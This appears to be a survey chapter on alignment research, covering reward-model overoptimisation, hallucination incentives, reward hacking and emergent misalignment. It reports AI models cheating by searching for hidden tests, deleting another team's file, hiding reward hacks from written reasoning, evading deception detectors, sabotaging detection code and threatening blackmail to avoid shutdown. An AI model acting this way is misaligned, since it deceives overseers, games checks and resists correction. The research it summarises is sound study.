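Adversarial training makes fragile patterns much less useful, because the attacker reverses them during training. One might therefore expect a classifier trained this way to use the features that people use. Earlier studies gave this some support. In 2020, for example, researchers made small, simple images on which a robust classifier and an ordinary one disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust one.

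Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust classifiers against each other. They chose two that performed well from each of the two main designs in image recognition, convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). The models' developers had trained all four to resist attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. The four correctly classified 71.0% to 79.7% of ordinary photographs, and 42.2% to 62.3% under a strong attack of that size.

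The researchers then generated pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. An image generator turned a list of numbers into a picture x, and a search program adjusted 130 numbers to minimise

−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

Here f₁(A | x) is the probability that the first classifier gives to label A, such as "lion", and f₂(B | x) is the probability that the second gives to label B, such as "race car". The sum is low only if both classifiers are confident in these labels. The generator was trained on natural photographs, so its pictures contained object-like shapes rather than just noise. The labels came from eight classes, which give 56 ordered pairs. There were six pairs of classifiers and three pictures for each combination of label pair and classifier pair, or 1,008 pictures in total.

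The researchers excluded four people for careless answers, leaving sixty participants. Each participant saw 168 pictures, chose between two labels for each, and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each picture.

Each classifier agreed with people at about the level of chance on images designed to make it disagree with another model: 51.3% of the time for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. By comparison, the majority judgement of the other nine viewers matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

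Part of this result follows from the design. On every picture, the two classifiers gave opposite answers and the person had to pick one, so exactly one classifier agreed with the person. The average agreement across all four classifiers therefore had to be about 50%, but individual classifiers could have been far from it. If one had shared people's categories, people would have agreed with it in most of its disagreements, and with the others less often. When Reznik and colleagues simulated that case, the classifier that shared people's categories agreed with the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, far more often than any of the real classifiers agreed with real people.

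Unclear pictures don't explain the result either. When all ten viewers chose the same label, the classifiers still agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, and when viewers said they were certain, agreement was 48.0% to 52.6%. On a measure that also took confidence into account, the relation was weak for the two convolutional networks, at 0.10 and 0.15, where 0 means no match and 1 means a perfect match.

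The classifiers did better on pictures designed to make other models disagree, matching people's answers 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust classifiers, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

The rise from about 50% to 67% suggests that much of the targeted failure was specific to the model under attack, like the adversarial bugs. The remaining 14 points are harder to explain this way, because nobody had searched for weaknesses in those 17 models. But the pictures were ones on which robust classifiers disagree, so 67.3% does not estimate agreement on everyday photographs.

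Among the 17 models, the more robust ones did not agree with people noticeably more often, though with so few models only a fairly strong relation would have been detectable. Reznik and colleagues attribute this to the fact that adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only within a small distance of the training photographs. It does not directly train the classifier to separate "lion" from "race car" in pictures further away, which people sort consistently.

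The researchers acknowledge several limits. They tested robustness to only one kind of attack. They used models that others had trained with different methods and data, so they can't say what caused the differences between the models. They also had only one copy of each model, so they can't separate the weaknesses of a design from those of a single training run. The results from 50 copies of ResNet-50 suggest that the training run could matter. People may each have their own blind spots of the same kind, but finding them would require running such a search on one person's vision. Every classifier in the study was robust, so the study doesn't measure how much adversarial training helped.

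### Training on the costs of mistakes

A classifier can learn an unintended rule from a loss that only counts labels, and a natural remedy is to put more of the intended objective into the loss. Missing a case of pneumonia may kill a patient, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary check, so engineers often train medical classifiers with a loss that penalises missed cases more heavily. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that this can make the predictions worse, even when errors are weighted as they are in that loss.

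They compared two ways of handling a disease that matters 99 times as much as any other class. In *weighted training*, the loss itself contains the factor of 99. In *ex post weighting*, the model trains on an ordinary loss and learns plain probabilities, and the engineers adjust its output afterwards. With two classes, if the model's probability of disease is q, the adjusted prediction is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

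A probability of 5% becomes 84%, for example. If both methods led to the same knowledge of X-rays, they would give the same predictions.

Autor and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays and the standard image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They scored both methods by the weighted loss and a weighted measure of correct classifications. They trained each model five times, and the table gives the averages.

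| Class given 99 times the weight | Weighted loss (lower is better): weighted training → ex post weighting | Classification score (higher is better): weighted training → ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 → 0.749 | 0.292 → 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 → 0.347 | 0.355 → 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 → 0.383 | 0.333 → 0.333 |
| Infiltration (abnormal lung shadow) | 0.214 → 0.211 | 0.597 → 0.597 |
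| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 → 0.024 | 0.988 → 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 → 0.159 | 0.960 → 0.969 |

Ex post weighting had the lower average loss in every case, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. The benefit for final decisions was smaller, at nearly 6% for pneumonia but zero, to three decimal places, for two of the lung and heart conditions. Each figure is the best result during training, picked using the test pictures themselves, which overstates how well both methods perform.

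Without the adjustment after training, models trained on the ordinary loss did much worse on the weighted loss than models with weighted training. The experiment therefore supports accounting for how serious different mistakes are after training rather than during it.

Autor and colleagues explain the result through incentives. A loss affects both how a model's outputs reflect what it has learned and how strongly training pushes it to learn more. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 70% chance of pneumonia, and further learning could split the group into two equal subgroups with chances of 50% and 90%. Under the ordinary loss, that split would reduce the group's average loss by about 0.10. Under the weighted loss, it would change the model's output from 99.6% for everyone to 99.0% for one subgroup and 99.9% for the other, reducing the loss by only about 0.003. This figure assumes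 that half of all patients are ill and that the weights are scaled as the researchers scaled them, so that a model that outputs only how common each class is has the same loss either way. Training with the weighted loss therefore pushes much less hard towards features that separate the two subgroups.

This explanation is incomplete. If failing to treat a sick patient is 99 times as bad as treating a healthy one, a doctor should act on any probability above 1%, and so would treat both groups anyway. The harm has to arise indirectly, perhaps because features that separate those patients also help with doubtful cases near 1%. Autor and colleagues also note that the weighted loss gives a stronger incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so it could work better in some settings. They tested only classification, without distribution shift.

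Still, the finding complicates a common view of alignment, in which developers write down what they want and train on it as directly as possible. The human-specified costs were precise and, by assumption, correct, yet a system trained directly on them learned less and did worse than one that first learned calibrated probabilities.

### Why language models guess

Scoring also affects whether a language model answers "I don't know". A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood presented as fact in a language model's output. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

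Their explanation has two parts, and the first concerns plain error. Kalai and colleagues proved that pre-training leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training data is true. They compared writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid, on a mixture of half true statements and half random falsehoods. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. Their theorem states that

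error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − (valid statements / false statements) − δ

The second term is small when there are many more wrong answers than acceptable ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and only two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration, which pre-training tends to keep small. A model that misjudges 10% of birthday statements should therefore write false ones nearly 20% of the time.

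Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know one if it has seen it. The researchers showed that in a simplified setting, the rate of false answers is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This share matters because it estimates how many similar facts the model has never seen. National capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

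Other false answers arise because language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and got it right.

None of this forces a finished assistant to state falsehoods, because it can decline to answer. The second part of the explanation is that developers mostly judge models by accuracy, which scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave only partial credit.

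Suppose a model has a probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs L points. Its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L, while declining scores 0. Answering is worthwhile only if

p > L / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer carries no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should guess only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if it is more than 75% sure. A guess with a 30% chance of being correct is worth an average of 0.3 points with no penalty and −0.4 points with a penalty of 1.

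The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models over a whole test. For example, two models with the same knowledge might take a 100-question test, each with a 95% chance of being right on any of 60 questions and a 30% chance on any of the other 40. If one model answers everything, it gets 69 right and 31 wrong on average. If the other declines the 40 hard questions, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong on average.

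| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guesser | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 57 |
| 1 | 38 | 54 |
| 3 | −24 | 48 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a developer who keeps the best-scoring version of a model will keep the one that guesses when unsure. Using the score as a training reward directly encourages the same behaviour. The score is then a faulty proxy for intended behaviour, since OpenAI's published guidelines for its models treat giving no answer as better than giving a wrong one. Letting the model search the web would not remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

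Declining can also require less ability than answering. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can respond that it doesn't know, while one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. More capable models therefore don't necessarily give fewer false answers.

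### Abstention in models tested in 2026

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, measured these effects on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Under the usual instructions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and the newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, so o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined to answer 63.2%.

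The researchers then added a sentence telling both models that only correct answers earned credit, so they should always make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer. It got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of its extra answers were right, so it had been right to decline most of those questions before. For this model, the change in the rate of false answers came mostly from which questions it answered, not from what it knew.

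In February 2026, the researchers ran a larger test on four leading models. They also tried a simple check where the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results under the usual instructions, with wrong and declined answers calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right / wrong / declined | Right / wrong / declined with the check |
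|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed a third of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.5 and about two-thirds from each of the others. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who went by accuracy alone would reject it. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in each question, the check raised the score of all four models at every penalty they tried, including zero. (With no penalty, the models used the second answer to choose the better of the two instead of declining.)

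This shows that the choice of score can determine whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers' pursuit of accuracy. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scores. Stating the rule also makes the test less like ordinary use, since people seldom tell a chatbot how bad a mistake would be for them.

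Hallucination rates still differ widely among later models. The website Live in the Future cites figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for three models from spring 2026, with rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The site also reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly, so the 86% can't be a share of all questions. If it is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%.

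Low calibration error would not show that a model is reliable, because a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A reliable model declines to answer when its chance of being right is too low for the stakes. The four models in the February test declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

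The test's incentives can't explain those answers, because answering lowered the expected score under the stated rule. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, which would be a calibration failure. Or training that rewarded answering may have led them to answer despite the instructions. The scores alone don't distinguish these explanations, but researchers could ask each model how likely its answer is to be right and compare that with the threshold. A model that reports 40% confidence and answers anyway has failed to follow the rule, while one that wrongly reports 90% is overconfident.

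## Experiments in which a model is optimised against an imperfect judge

The scoring rule of an accuracy test shows why the test encourages guessing, but developers don't know in advance which bad answers a reward model will overrate. Researchers have studied this problem by optimising one model against another's scores and checking whether the first model's answers actually improve.

### Helper models

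FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, made the general argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay distinguishes the *main system*, which acts in the world, from the *helpers* that developers use to train or check it. Helpers include reward models and tools that inspect a model's internal values for signs of a hidden goal. Most proposals for aligning AI depend on helpers.

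The helpers that score a main system's outputs are also machine learning systems, so they probably have adversarial examples. FAR.AI knew of no system doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Training a main system on a helper's scores amounts to such an attack, because it favours outputs that the helper overrates. The training algorithm searches for these outputs, so the main system needn't be sophisticated or deceptive. Many methods for finding adversarial examples are much simpler than the networks they defeat.

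A highly skilled system can still have such weaknesses. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent to play against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. The opponent's training took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. Letting KataGo search further ahead helped, but an opponent of this kind still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. KataGo is trained entirely by resisting opponents, so Go should have been a hard case for the attackers.

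Whether a main system will exploit its helper depends on ability and incentive. Ability depends on how much computing the search for an exploit can use, and on how much the main system knows about the helper, from a general idea of the tests to full access to the helper's code and internal values. The incentive is strongest when the helper's output is the training reward. FAR.AI rated five methods by its own judgement:

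| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

*Scalable oversight* uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, for instance by having two models debate in front of them. This makes people harder to fool, but an output that fools both them and the AI helping them still earns a high reward. *Imitation learning* rewards a model for matching recorded examples. The model then gains little by fooling anyone, but its performance is limited to about human level.

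*Iterated distillation and amplification* tries to exceed that limit. A model that imitates people answers hard questions by passing parts of them to copies of itself, and developers then train a new model to imitate the combined result. Such a system is well placed to find its own weaknesses, but it has an incentive to avoid questions that would confuse its copies. If one copy gives a corrupted answer, the error can spread to the rest. An auditing tool that developers run once, after training, gives the main system no chance to learn to exploit it. FAR.AI still rated the incentive to do so as medium, because developers who see a bad result tend to adjust the training and try again.

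FAR.AI worries more about vulnerabilities in helper systems, such as reward models, than about vulnerabilities in the main system. If someone tricks an aligned main system, it does the wrong thing on that occasion but keeps the right aim, and it might even help to repair the weakness. If training exploits flaws in a reward model, however, the main system learns to do the wrong thing routinely, so the helper's lack of robustness makes the main system misaligned.

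This ranking depends on the stakes. An aligned assistant that controls a company's payments could lose all the money to one successful trick, and the essay accepts that states would have strong reasons to attack a capable system. A faulty helper can also be fairly harmless. In FAR.AI's example, a reward model for a driverless car gives +1 for arriving, −10 for crashing and, by mistake, +3 for repeatedly circling the block when an attacker has put certain stickers on the road signs. The car would waste its passengers' time near those stickers, but it would never gain by crashing.

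### A reward model in the place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first measurements behind this argument in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking the true quality of a model's answers during optimisation would have required huge numbers of human ratings, so they replaced people with a large reward model and defined its score, the *gold* score, as the true quality. This model, which had 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

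They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores. They measured how far this moved the language model using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of log(p_new / p_old) over the optimised model's answers. Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities of an answer under the optimised and original models. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000.

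With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the method. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, the gold score under best-of-n averages 0.76 with 10 drafts and peaks at 0.83 with about 43. It falls to 0.66 with 1,000 drafts and to 0.16 with 60,000, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000.

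The data included the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The original model's answers average 0 on the scale used here.

| Drafts | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
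| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between 10 and 100 drafts, the proxy score nearly quadrupled while the gold score fell below zero. The gold score's recovery further down shows how erratic the scores for a single question are. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the comparisons, and the extra length no longer helps. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real on average, so the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly. Larger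 reward models had a smaller β, which the researchers interpret as greater robustness.

More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many new ones helped substantially. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This counts against the idea that a stronger model always exploits its judge faster, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and thought their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

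The gold model stands in for human ratings, so the experiment also leaves out the error in those ratings that arises when people prefer an answer that only looks good.

### How much optimisation the ratings support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their simplified model, the true scores of all possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the answers suits any given question. If there are M comparisons to learn from, and optimisation may move the language model by a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true score is at most

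σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term in the brackets arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others. No method can do better than pick the best suitable answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of a set of normally distributed scores grows very slowly with the size of the set. If p is 0.001, for example, 30,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 2.9σ, and ten times as many allow only 3.6σ. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the KL divergence above 6.4 doesn't raise the limit, and optimising past that point risks exploiting the proxy.

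Aouad and colleagues tested the rule in a larger version of the 2022 experiment. The gold model had 70 billion parameters. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the number of drafts, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the pattern of steeply diminishing returns. The pattern persisted when noise changed a third of the labels.

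These experiments approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed set of answers, and they did not use human preferences. Still, they suggest that developers who want to optimise a little harder without losing quality will need to collect far more ratings.

### Cheating when a computer checks the answer

For some tasks, developers can replace the learned judge with a *checkable reward*, which comes from a test that a computer can run, such as a program's test suite. This leaves no reward model to exploit, but passing the tests is still only a proxy for solving the problem, because a model can also pass by finding someone else's solution.

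In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models unseen problems in an environment from which the answer couldn't leak. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. Their attempts ranged from looking through the project's history for an existing fix to searching the file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. The models did this mostly on the hardest problems.

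Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak. If so, they picked up the habit from a faulty reward and carried it over to a setting where it no longer worked, much as in goal misgeneralization. But Gui tested finished models, and such tests can't establish what training rewarded. Whether a search is cheating also depends on the instructions, since a human programmer might reasonably check a project's history for a fix.

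In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes reward hacking rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. The table combines rates from the tracker with those in Faisal and in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

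| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread shows that a high rate isn't inevitable in a capable model, but not what the developers with low rates did differently. Two Google models have very different rates, so the developer's general approach can't be the whole explanation. A low rate might also partly reflect evaluation awareness.

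Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This is closer to the broken vase in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* than to gaming a score. The rates also depend on how tempting the scenarios are, so they don't estimate how often these agents cheat in ordinary work. The rates may still matter beyond these tasks, since an Anthropic study from August 2026 links learning to cheat in training with more serious misbehaviour.

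A cheating rate is little help in identifying which part of training produced the cheating. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a method for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Developers could use it to compare explanations such as Gui's quantitatively.

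### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. Developers can read this reasoning to catch reward hacking, because a shortcut often appears there before the model takes it. The check is imperfect, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) suggests, and an accident at Google made this check much less reliable.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the accident, in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly let the penalty cover the model's written reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes. They describe a small training run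 that was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The features associated with reward hacks increased by 26% over the run, but anyone who tracked only the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If hacks also increased by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start of the run, the number that the reasoning didn't mention would have risen from 112 to 459, while the number that it did mention would have fallen only from 888 to 801. The much larger drop in hacking words suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned, or described them in other terms.

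In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the amount the model wrote about hacks stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but weaker evidence that it changed how much the model hacked, since hacking might have increased without any penalty on the reasoning.

Before the accident, the model had no incentive to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. The penalty created one, and the reasoning began to look better while becoming a worse guide to the model's behaviour. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

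### Limiting the damage from a faulty judge

If optimisation first helps and then harms, developers can stop early. One common method keeps the model close to its starting point by adding a penalty for KL divergence to the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training sooner. It raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Outside an experiment, developers have no gold score with which to judge when to stop. They can pay people to rate a sample of answers from time to time, or use a more cautious way of choosing answers, such as the method for which Huang and colleagues proved a limit on regret.

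KL divergence is also an unreliable measure of how much a model has been optimised against its judge. Reinforcement learning increased KL divergence far more than best-of-n did for a similar gain in gold score, and a very small but well-aimed change to a model could in principle do great harm. Limiting KL divergence can still help when the judge is not a reward model. When FAR.AI trained models against a detector that read their internal activity for signs of deception, the models could learn to alter that activity or to write justifications that got past the detector. A strong enough limit on KL divergence, combined with a penalty from the detector, suppressed both behaviours.

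Refreshing human feedback deals with the distribution shift more directly. Developers optimise for a while, have people rate the new answers, retrain the reward model on those ratings and continue. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. If the model covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, its final gold score is higher by

βd log k

A single round that peaks at distance d gains βd there, so splitting the same distance into three rounds would roughly double the gain. This calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The result can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

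New ratings help only if people notice what has gone wrong. In a 2017 experiment, a robotic hand that learned from human feedback appeared to grasp a ball without doing so, and more feedback from the same camera angle might have rewarded the same behaviour again. FAR.AI also points out that reward models give high scores to some gibberish even when developers keep updating them.

Another option is an ensemble, a group of reward models that must all approve an answer. If three models each overrate one answer in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, all three overrate only one answer in a billion. But if a tenth of each model's mistakes are common to all three, they jointly overrate about one in 10,000, which a long enough search will still find. Adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. FAR.AI's attack on KataGo won about 3% of games against two other Go programs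 it had never practised on, a low rate but better than human professionals achieve. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. In the title of one, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues state that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

FAR.AI prefers training methods that still work when some helpers fail. It recommends keeping helpers out of training wherever possible, so that the main system isn't optimised against them, and using several different kinds of checks, so that at least one might give a warning. Google's accident supports the first recommendation, since the reasoning became less informative once training acted on it.

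Reward models can't be kept out of training, because they supply the reward. FAR.AI instead suggests periodically returning the main system to an earlier version and training it again with the current reward model. An exploit that works once is then tolerable, provided that the reward model has learned to detect it by the next training run. Large differences between the versions trained with the old and new reward models would also help to reveal exploits. The essay reports no experiment on this scheme, and repeated training would be expensive for a large model.

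Separate checks lose some of their value if developers keep retraining until a model passes. If each bad model independently has a 5% chance of passing an audit, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. An audit can therefore select for bad models that pass, even if developers never use its results in the reward.

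## Experiments on how far alignment training of language models carries over

Developers can train a language model on only a limited set of situations. They show it good answers, or reward it for producing them, and hope it will behave as well everywhere else. Alignment training therefore has to keep working under distribution shift, just as a cow detector does.

Alignment training sometimes failed to carry over to agentic tasks in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in May 2025. In a fictional test, a model working as a company's email agent learned that an employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the problem to gaps in the alignment training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tool use. Such training had been enough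 for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Training a language model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it eight selected open-ended questions about other subjects. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

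The researchers also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests to give an innocent reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone can't have caused the effect. The effect depended on what the exchange implied about whoever was writing the code.

Later experiments confirmed the effect but found that it varies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the training on GPT-4o, and misbehaviour rose on all six of its tests. The increase was 23.1 percentage points for deception, 19.5 for TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 13.4 for a general test of alignment. Deception may have risen most because the training answers contained flaws that were hidden from the user. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code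 with training on secure code in two GPT models and two large Qwen models from Alibaba, taking 30 answers to each of Betley's eight questions. Training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models. An earlier study, cited in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found no such effect in the smaller Qwen3-32B.

Among open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, those that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment from the insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. One proposed explanation is that their good behaviour depends heavily on a single direction in their internal activity, so disturbing it affects many kinds of behaviour. A simpler possibility is that a model with a higher starting score can lose more points.

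The damage also varies across questions and is partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity on test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. They found that fine-tuning shifted this activity in similar directions for training examples and test questions. They also tried different training schedules, but no strong run learned the narrow task equally well while keeping better alignment elsewhere.

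### Reward hacking that spreads

A model can also learn harmful behaviour without anyone writing bad examples for it. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the company's real training. They had first given it documents or instructions describing ways to cheat, such as making a test program exit early so it reports success. Once the model was cheating regularly, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

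After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, this model behaved well in chat but kept misbehaving in agentic tasks, much as Claude 4 had. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. A third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This reduced misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated almost every time it could. The researchers suggest that permission weakens the association between cheating and being an assistant that does harm. The innocent reason given in Betley's classroom data may have worked the same way.

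*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the spread of misalignment, and the benefit of inoculation prompting, in a simple environment that anyone can use. Environments that were harder to cheat in also reduced misalignment. The researchers then tried to reduce it by generating documents meant to change what the model associated with reward hacking, and training the model on them before reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour in tests suggested that it had absorbed the new belief, but cheating still made it more misaligned. Documents did influence what the model learned from reinforcement learning when they taught it a new association rather than replacing an old one.

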